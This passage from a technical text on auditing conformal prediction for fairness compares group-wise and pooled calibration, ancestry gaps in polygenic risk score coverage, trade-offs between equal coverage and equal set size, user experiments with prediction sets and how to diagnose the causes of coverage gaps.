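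Group-wise calibration narrowed the spread between the groups' average coverages to 3.8 points but widened the average gap within splits to 14.7 points. Each group had about as many calibration members as test members, so setting a separate threshold for each group added about as much random variation as the test sample did. The study's appendix also cites rounding, but rounding creates a difference of 0.7 points between the smallest and largest groups, which is far too small to explain the 14.7-point gap.

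A compromise between the two methods worked at least as well as either. The researchers moved each group's threshold towards the pooled one, giving the group's own threshold a weight of n/(n + 50), where n is the group's number of calibration members. The average gap within splits was 13.3 points, which is too small an improvement over pooled calibration to matter. The average coverages ranged from 89.5% to 92.9%. The compromise has no coverage guarantee.

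Group-wise calibration did reduce the gap, from 13.8 to 10.9 points, for a simple baseline that gave everyone the same probabilities. The study attributes this to the baseline's scores hardly differing between groups, which kept their thresholds close to the pooled one, but thresholds that hardly moved could not have reduced the gap by 3 points. A more likely reason is that the baseline's scores depended only on people's answers and a random number. Each group's mix of answers was about the same in every split, so separate thresholds could remove real differences while adding little noise.

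The score also limits what the audit measures. An answer's score is the total predicted probability of all more negative answers, plus a random part of its own probability. "Very negative" therefore has a low score for almost everyone and nearly always enters the set. Only answers at the positive end are left out, so a miss means that someone was more positive about AI than the set allowed. The reported coverages don't show whether the model overlooks unexpectedly negative people more often in some groups than in others.

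### Ancestries missing from the calibration data

A polygenic risk score combines many small genetic effects into an estimate of a person's disease risk. Most such scores come from studies of people with European ancestry and work less well for others. *Improving the reliability of polygenic risk score-based prediction* (Kodji, Attaoua and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conformal prediction sets built on these scores remain reliable across ancestries. The predicted outcomes were stroke, heart attack and reduced kidney function in people with type 2 diabetes. The test data came from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and included 17,574 White British, 1,145 South Asian and 749 African or Caribbean participants.

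The researchers first trained and calibrated the models on 4,098 people of European ancestry from a clinical trial called ADVANCE. They then repeated the work with the White British participants from UK Biobank and tested those models on the South Asian group and the African and Caribbean group. The method is called Mondrian because it sets separate thresholds for people with and without each complication. It did not calibrate separately by ancestry, and neither calibration set included anyone from the latter two groups, so the usual coverage guarantee did not apply to them.

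The table converts the reported miss rates into coverage. The nominal level was 95%.

| Training and calibration data | Outcome | White British | South Asian | African or Caribbean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADVANCE | Stroke | 96.2% | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| ADVANCE | Heart attack | 97.3% | 97.7% | 92.4% |
| White British, UK Biobank | Stroke | – | 94.2% | 93.6% |
| White British, UK Biobank | Heart attack | – | 93.8% | 90.1% |

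The clearest shortfall is for heart attacks among African and Caribbean participants. The Wilson interval for their coverage is 90.3% to 94.1% with the ADVANCE models and 87.8% to 92.1% with the UK Biobank models. The shortfall remained when all the data came from UK Biobank, so differences between the two studies cannot fully explain it. Income, lifestyle and treatment may also differ between the groups, and Kodji and colleagues had no comparable data on them, so the results don't establish that genes are the cause.

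For reduced kidney function, coverage ranged from 88.9% to 93.3% across the groups and training sets. All of these figures are below 95%, so coverage was also too low for participants of European ancestry. Kodji and colleagues also tried a newer definition of reduced kidney function that does not adjust for race, which reclassified 15 African and Caribbean participants as having the condition. With this definition, coverage for African and Caribbean participants was 89.2% with the ADVANCE models and 92.6% with the UK Biobank models.

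At the 5% level, the method kept to the chosen error rate in only 5 of the 15 combinations of outcome, ancestry and training data, although Kodji and colleagues conclude that it did so in most settings. They also write that miss rates for stroke were consistently below 5%, but the UK Biobank models missed 5.8% of South Asian and 6.4% of African and Caribbean participants. Both excesses are small enough to be due to chance.

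Their charts may have made the errors look smaller because they show actual miss rates against every target from 0% to 100%. On that scale, a miss rate of 9.9% looks close to a target of 5%, although it is almost twice as high.

Good overall coverage can also hide poor coverage among people who have the complication. Of the 749 African and Caribbean participants, 43 had had a stroke, and the ADVANCE models' prediction sets for stroke missed the true outcome for about 19. If all 19 were among those 43, coverage for stroke patients would be only 56%. Separate thresholds are meant to prevent this, but they don't guarantee coverage for an ancestry absent from the calibration data. An auditor should report coverage separately for people with and without the complication.

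"Coverage" has other meanings in this line of research. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Translating polygenic risk scores for clinical use by estimating the confidence bounds*, use it for the proportion of a sample with a correct prediction at a chosen error rate. Kodji and colleagues use it for the proportion of people whose set contains exactly one label. They list a "coverage" of about 10% for heart attacks among White British participants, although the sets contained the true label for 97.3% of them. Most people's sets contained both labels, so they always included the true one.

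### Comparing the four audits

The coverage figures from these audits cannot be averaged or ranked, because a miss is a different event in each.

| Audit | Groups | Smallest group | Nominal level | What counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 2 | 6,016 people | 90% | Use of care falls outside the interval |
| Alzheimer's disease | 17 | 40 test visits | 90% and 95% | Any one of up to 26 measurements falls outside its interval |
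| Opinions about AI | 12 | 105 people | 90% | The person is more positive than the set allows |
| Diabetes complications | 3 | 749 people | 95% | The set omits the true label |

In the first three audits, overall coverage was close to or above the nominal level, but some groups had coverage below it. Disadvantaged groups did not always have the lower coverage. White people had lower coverage in the medical data, and non-white patients were over-covered in one of the Alzheimer's cohorts. An auditor who checked only groups that usually face discrimination would have missed the gap in the medical data.

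Group-wise calibration produced almost equal coverage when each group had thousands of people in the calibration set, and failed badly when each had about three. In the survey, where groups had between 32 and 355 people in the calibration set, its results depended on whether the researchers looked at single splits or at averages over many splits. The diabetes audit did not try separate thresholds by ancestry. It had 749 African and Caribbean participants, of whom 50 had had a heart attack, so thresholds for people with that complication would have been based on very few cases.

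The diabetes audit is the only one that tested groups absent from the calibration data. The other three drew their calibration and test sets at random from the same datasets, so they cannot show how coverage would change in a new hospital or a later survey. None of the four examined a predictor that an organisation was already using. Their main texts give no confidence interval for the gap between two named groups, and none tested whether coverage was equal across groups within a set tolerance.

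## What a coverage gap means once set size and use are considered

Suppose a hospital predicts length of stay by ignoring patients' records and drawing a random number for each patient. Nine times in ten it outputs an interval containing every possible length of stay, and otherwise it outputs an empty set. Coverage is exactly 90% in every group, at every feature value and for every outcome. A table of coverage by group would look perfect, even though the sets are useless for predicting how long any patient will stay.

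Deng and colleagues describe this rule for intervals that have only a lower limit. A stricter condition called multivalidity excludes it by requiring 90% coverage among the members of a group who received the same limit. The random rule fails this condition because it covers everyone who gets a full interval and no one who gets an empty set. But multivalidity can make intervals much longer, and an auditor can detect the rule more simply by measuring set size.

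### Set size and the interval score

The average set size in group g is

(1/n(g)) · Σ |C(x)|,

where |C(x)| is the length of a person's interval or the number of labels in their set, and the sum runs over the group's members. Size does not depend on the outcome, so the auditor can include people whose outcomes are missing.

An average set size of two labels could mean that everyone gets two, or that half the group gets one and the other half three. The auditor should also report the shares of sets that are empty, contain a single label or contain every label. If group-wise calibration gives a small group infinite intervals, the group's average interval length is infinite too, so the share of infinite intervals is more informative.

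For intervals, the interval score combines length and misses in one number:

(U − L) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the nearer end, if it lies outside).

Lower scores are better. At α = 0.1, each day outside the interval adds as much to the score as 20 days of interval length. With the hospital's interval of 1.56 to 8.44 days, a patient who stays 8 days scores 6.9, one who stays 9 days scores 18.1 and one who stays 40 days scores 638. The expected score is lowest when the ends of the interval are the true 5th and 95th percentiles, so a vendor cannot improve it by making intervals needlessly long or short.

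The table applies these measures to the hospital's two age groups from the first example. The standard deviation of the forecast errors is 2.00 days for younger patients and 2.45 days for older ones.

| Threshold | Measure | Under 75 | 75 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Coverage | 91.5% | 84% |
| | Interval length | 6.9 days | 6.9 days |
| | Average interval score | 8.27 | 10.44 |
| Separate | Coverage | 90% | 90% |
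| | Interval length | 6.6 days | 8.1 days |
| | Average interval score | 8.25 | 10.11 |

Separate thresholds improve the score in both groups, although they lengthen the older patients' intervals. Older patients still have the worse score because their stays are harder to predict. The score is therefore better for comparing two methods within a group than for comparing two groups. It is also sensitive to extreme outcomes. In a group of 150, a single 40-day stay would add about 4 days to the average score.

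### Why equal coverage and equal set size conflict

Replacing the pooled threshold with separate thresholds closes the 7.5-point coverage gap between the two age groups, but their interval lengths, which were equal, then differ by 1.5 days. Gao and colleagues prove two theorems about this conflict between equal coverage and equal length. The theorems apply to groups named in advance and to the ideal thresholds that unlimited calibration data would give.

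One theorem gives conditions under which equal coverage leaves set sizes unequal. It assumes that each group's scores are continuous and that raising the threshold never shrinks a group's average set. It also assumes that at least one other group needs a threshold equal to or higher than a reference group's. At the reference group's threshold, every such group must have sets that are larger on average than the reference group's by at least some positive amount c. When each group then gets the threshold that covers exactly 90% of it, these groups' sets are still larger on average by at least c, because moving up from the reference threshold cannot shrink their average set.

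The hospital does not meet this condition, since all its intervals have the same length at any shared threshold. Lengths still differ between age groups because older patients need a higher threshold, and a higher threshold makes intervals longer. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. The conflict is also not inevitable, because a group that needs a higher threshold might have smaller sets at any given threshold, and the two effects could cancel.

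The other theorem starts from equal set size. Let λ(g) be the average set size at which group g has 90% coverage, and suppose that every group instead gets sets of average size λ. Between a group's two thresholds, coverage must rise by at least m > 0 per unit of threshold and average size by at most V. Then

- a group with λ(g) < λ has coverage at least (m/V)(λ − λ(g)) above 90%,
- a group with λ(g) > λ has coverage at least (m/V)(λ(g) − λ) below 90%.

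If λ lies strictly between two groups' own sizes, their coverage gap is at least the minimum over-coverage of one group plus the minimum under-coverage of the other. For the hospital, λ is 6.88 days, and the groups' own sizes are 6.58 days for the younger patients and 8.06 for the older ones. Each extra day of threshold adds two days of length, so V = 2, and raises coverage by at least 9.1 points for the younger patients and 8.4 for the older ones. The formulas give at least 1.4 points of over-coverage for the younger patients and 5.0 points of under-coverage for the older ones. Before rounding, these sum to 6.3 points, and the actual gap is 7.5.

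Giving both groups intervals of equal size doesn't have to leave either under-covered. If the hospital gave every patient the 8.06-day interval used for older patients, coverage would be 90% for older patients and 95.6% for younger ones. The younger patients' intervals would then be 1.5 days longer than they need.

The theorems do not imply that the conflict is always large. Gao and colleagues measured it in three datasets: biographies labelled by occupation (Bias in Bios), photographs of people at work (FACET) and sentence pairs from different genres (MultiNLI). The table gives root-mean-square changes across groups at 90% nominal coverage.

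| Dataset | Groups | Coverage deviation, pooled | Change in set size after equalising coverage | Change in coverage after equalising set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | 2 genders | 0.15 points | 0.005 labels | 0.17 points |
| FACET | 4 age groups | 0.8 points | 0.17 labels | 2.0 points |
| MultiNLI | 10 genres | 1.5 points | 0.05 labels | 2.1 points |

For the biographies, the choice of criterion makes almost no practical difference with this classifier. It matters more in FACET. An auditor can check how much it matters in a given case by computing both sets of thresholds.

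### Experiments with people who use prediction sets

Romano and colleagues regard unequal lengths under equal coverage as useful information. A long interval shows the decision maker that the model's prediction for a person is very uncertain. If the model fits one group badly because another supplied most of the data, the wider intervals reveal this and should prompt the user to collect more data. Giving the older patients shorter intervals would hide the problem, because a nurse would still read "90%" while the intervals covered 84%.

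The objection to this view is that people may make worse decisions with larger sets. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested this in preregistered randomised experiments with 600 paid participants. The tasks were to identify

- a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, with 20 options and four age groups (FACET),
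- a person's occupation from a short biography, with 10 options and two genders (Bias in Bios),
- an actor's emotion from a recording, with 8 options and two genders (RAVDESS).

The demographic groups are those of the people in the photographs, biographies and recordings, not the participants. For each task, 50 participants worked without help and another 150 saw prediction sets, with 50 assigned to each of three methods: pooled calibration, group-wise calibration and a method that fixes the average set size. After 20 practice questions, each participant answered 50 more, choosing one option each time and then seeing the correct answer.

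For each group, the researchers divided the odds of a correct answer with prediction sets by the odds without them. This odds ratio is above 1 if the sets helped. The researchers then divided the largest odds ratio by the smallest, so 1 means all groups benefited equally. Their statistical model accounted for multiple answers from the same participant and for the difficulty of each question.

| Task | Calibration | Coverage gap | Set-size gap | Largest ÷ smallest benefit |
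|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Pooled | 11.4 points | 0.75 labels | 1.26 |
| | Group-wise | 2.6 points | 3.16 labels | 1.51 |
| Biographies | Pooled | 2.7 points | 0.03 labels | 1.12 |
| | Group-wise | 0.0 points | 0.43 labels | 1.33 |
| Recordings | Pooled | 3.9 points | 0.07 labels | 1.01 |
| | Group-wise | 0.6 points | 0.71 labels | 1.28 |

Group-wise calibration made the benefits less equal in all three tasks. For photographs of older people, the odds ratio fell from 1.08 to 0.91, so the sets may have made participants less accurate than they were without help.

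Cresswell and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the figures in the last column. Chance inflates these figures in the same way as it inflates a max–min gap. The evidence about older people is especially weak because they appear in only 91 of the 1,400 test photographs, so each set of 50 participants gave about 160 answers about them. With so few answers, an odds ratio of 0.91 is compatible with true values from roughly 0.6 to 1.4.

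The two tasks with two groups provide better evidence because each group gave about 1,200 answers for each kind of set. Switching from pooled to group-wise sets multiplied the benefit for women relative to men by about 1.5 for biographies and 1.3 for recordings. These shifts are roughly 3 and 2 standard errors from no change, assuming participants answered between half and four fifths of the questions correctly and ignoring correlation between answers from the same participant. The shift is therefore probably real for biographies and less certain for recordings.

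Across tasks and methods, differences in benefit followed differences in set size and in the share of single-label sets, but not differences in coverage. Cresswell and colleagues conclude that practitioners should equalise set size instead of coverage. Their evidence comes from nine combinations of task and method. The methods that equalised coverage also made set sizes less equal, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of coverage and set size.

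Small sets also suit these tasks, because participants had to pick one label and a short list containing the right one makes that easier. By contrast, when a nurse reserves a bed until the upper end of an interval, a stay beyond that end does harm however short the interval was. Cresswell and colleagues tested only classification, so their results do not show how unequal interval lengths would affect the nurse's decisions.

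### Language models in place of participants

Liu and colleagues repeated the three tasks with language models making the decisions and added a fourth, predicting income brackets from American census data. The model received the question, the full list of options and the prediction set, and answered each question four to eight times. For the biographies, 60,000 answers from GPT-4o-mini cost $0.82, whereas the human experiments had cost about £1,500 for 30,000 answers.

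The table shows how much more the sets helped the group that benefited most than the group that benefited least, so 26% corresponds to a ratio of 1.26.

| Task | People, pooled | People, group-wise | Language model, pooled | Language model, group-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 26% | 51% | 9% | 38% |
| Biographies | 12% | 33% | 7% | 8% |
| Recordings | 1% | 28% | 11% | 79% |

Group-wise sets produce the larger disparity in every task for both people and models, but the size of the disparity differs between people and models. It also depends on which model is used. For the biographies, replacing GPT-4o-mini with Llama-3.2-3B raised the figures to 50% and 66%.

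The agreement on order is weaker evidence than it appears, because it depends on adjusting for how often the model chose an answer from the set. Without this adjustment, the order for biographies reverses, with 27% for pooled sets and 10% for group-wise ones. Liu and colleagues cite this mismatch with the human results as a reason for adjusting, so the agreement afterwards is not an independent test. The human results were not adjusted in this way. The model also decides whether to use a set after seeing it, so adjusting for that choice can remove part of the effect under study. Letting the adjustment differ between groups hardly changed the results, but this does not show whether the adjustment should be made at all.

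Even after the adjustment, the difference between 7% and 8% may be due to chance. Averaged over 1,000 resamples of the answers, the figures are 9.0% and 9.7%, each with a standard error of 0.22 points. That appears to be the standard error of the average, in which case individual resamples varied by about 7 points, enough to reverse the order.

Language models also rely on the sets in a way that people may not. In the emotion task, GPT-4o's audio model was right 21% of the time without help and 44% with pooled sets, and it was never right when it answered outside the set. A decision maker this weak at the task gains mainly by choosing from a shortlist, so shorter lists help almost automatically. In early tests, more capable models followed the sets even more closely. The evaluator can help decide which methods to test on people, as Liu and colleagues intend, but it cannot replace those tests.

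They also compared five calibration methods on each task. Disparities in benefit tended to rise with the set-size gap and fall as the coverage gap grew. They recommend label-clustered calibration, which sets one threshold for each cluster of labels with similar scores and does not use demographic groups. It produced less disparity than pooled calibration for biographies and incomes but slightly more for photographs and recordings. It does not guarantee any particular coverage for any demographic group.

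Prediction sets can cover groups equally, or benefit them equally, without helping any of them much. For biographies, a method that limits set size and lets coverage vary had a disparity in benefit of only 0.3%, but it raised accuracy only from 79.0% to 79.4%, while pooled sets raised it to 80.7%. In the income task, group-wise sets had a slightly smaller disparity than pooled ones (17.5% against 19.4%), but accuracy was 14.9% with them and 14.7% without any sets. The group-wise sets did not equalise coverage in that task either. An auditor who can observe decisions should therefore report each group's accuracy with and without the sets, alongside the ratio of benefits.

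Whether equal coverage or equal set size matters more depends on how people use the sets. If users rely on the stated probability, for example to reserve beds or set aside money, a coverage gap misleads them directly. If they choose one option from a list, the auditor should give more weight to set size and, where possible, test the decisions themselves. The audit table should include both coverage and set size, because a vendor can usually improve one by making the other worse.

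### When one group has more easy cases

A group can have shorter intervals on average merely because more of its members are easy to predict. Suppose that the hospital uses a score that adapts interval length to each patient, and that it admits equal numbers from two ethnic groups:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planned admissions | 80% | 30% |
| Average length, planned admissions | 5 days | 4 days |
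| Average length, emergencies | 10 days | 9 days |
| Average length, everyone | 6.0 days | 7.5 days |

Group 1's intervals are 1.5 days shorter overall, although they are a day longer for both kinds of admission. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison changes direction when the data are divided. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tilted Mondrian*, split the overall difference into two parts:

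Σ π₁(z) · [V₁(z) − V₂(z)] + Σ [π₁(z) − π₂(z)] · V₂(z).

Here z is the kind of admission, π is its share of a group's patients and V is the average set size. The first sum is the difference in set size between groups for patients with the same kind of admission, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = +1 day. The second is the composition effect, 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 9 = −2.5 days. They add up to the overall difference of −1.5 days.

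Standardisation removes the composition effect by averaging both groups over the same mix of patients. *Tilted Mondrian* estimates e, the probability that a person with a given profile belongs to group 1, then weights members of group 1 by 1 − e and members of group 2 by e. This gives most influence to profiles that are common in both groups and leaves the prediction sets unchanged. In the example, e is 0.73 for planned admissions and 0.22 for emergencies, so planned admissions make up 58% of each weighted group. The average lengths become 7.1 and 6.1 days, and the one-day difference reappears.

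Real data contain many kinds of case, so the paper builds the profile from the model's outputs, such as its predicted probabilities. It then counts, across many nominal levels, how often the overall difference and the difference within a category have opposite signs. For the biographies, standardisation reduced these reversals from 20 to 2. In 2017 data on Americans' incomes, reversals rose from 182 to 202, but the number involving substantial differences fell from 27 to zero. The weights also reduced the effective sample size by 2% to 39%, depending on the dataset.

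If group 2 has more emergencies because its members struggle to get appointments, standardisation removes a disadvantage that patients experience, so the standardised figure is not necessarily fairer. An auditor should report the raw average to show the uncertainty each group faces and the standardised figure to show how similar cases compare, and should name the profile used. The analysis is descriptive, as the paper acknowledges, and does not show that group membership causes the remaining difference.

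The same decomposition works for coverage if the coverage indicator replaces set size. Even when men and women were calibrated separately, coverage in the biographies differed by up to 16.1 points between men and women in the same occupation. The paper's remedy raises scores where a group is better covered and lowers them where it is worse covered, then recalibrates each group to keep its coverage guarantee. This reduced the worst gap to 9.0 points and barely changed average set size. In a dataset on how Americans spend their time, the worst gap rose from 1.0 to 1.3 points.

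### Finding the cause of a gap

Once an audit has ruled out chance and record errors, the remedy depends on the cause of the coverage gap. The checks below should use forecast errors or interval scores on held-out people, because recalibration can equalise coverage without improving the model.

| Possible cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Less training data | Retrain with increasing amounts of the group's data and see whether its errors are still falling | Collect more data on the group |
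| Poorer features | Compare missing and inaccurate entries between groups, then add better information for a sample and see whether errors fall | Record better information |
| Noisier outcomes | See whether errors stay high with ample data and the best available features | Accept longer intervals |
| Biased forecasts | Compare the average signed error and the direction of misses | Correct the forecasts |
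| Shift | Compare the group's coverage in held-out data from the calibration period with its coverage in recent data | Recalibrate or retrain on recent data |

To test whether a shortage of training data explains the smaller group's higher errors, the auditor can also cut the larger group's data to the same size and retrain the model. If the larger group's errors then rise to the smaller group's level, the amount of data can explain the difference. If they remain much lower, something else is involved.

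Noise in the outcomes is harder to establish, because an unrecorded feature might have made them predictable. Older patients' stays may look random until the hospital records whether someone can care for them at home. The auditor can say only that the available features don't explain the remaining variation. Romano and colleagues recommend collecting data when interval lengths are unequal, but more records of the same kind will shorten the intervals only if a shortage of records made them long.

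A coverage gap can have several causes at once. If the older group's coverage was 84% in the calibration period and is 79% now, a shift may explain the 5-point drop but not the 6-point gap that already existed. Reweighting the old data to match the current mix of patients separates a change in the group's makeup from a change in outcomes among similar patients.

Group-wise recalibration can bring a group's expected coverage to 90%, whatever caused the gap, if the calibration data resemble the people the model will serve. It cannot make the forecasts more accurate, and it adds random variation when the group is small. After the population shifts, recalibrating with old data would restore coverage only for the old population.

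Recalibration is also a poor substitute for correcting biased forecasts. In the earlier example, forecasts for older patients were 0.65 days too short. Intervals extending 3.46 days on either side of the forecast covered 90% of these patients, but most of the misses were long stays. Correcting the forecasts would reduce the distance needed for 90% coverage to 3.29 days and leave 5% of patients beyond each end.
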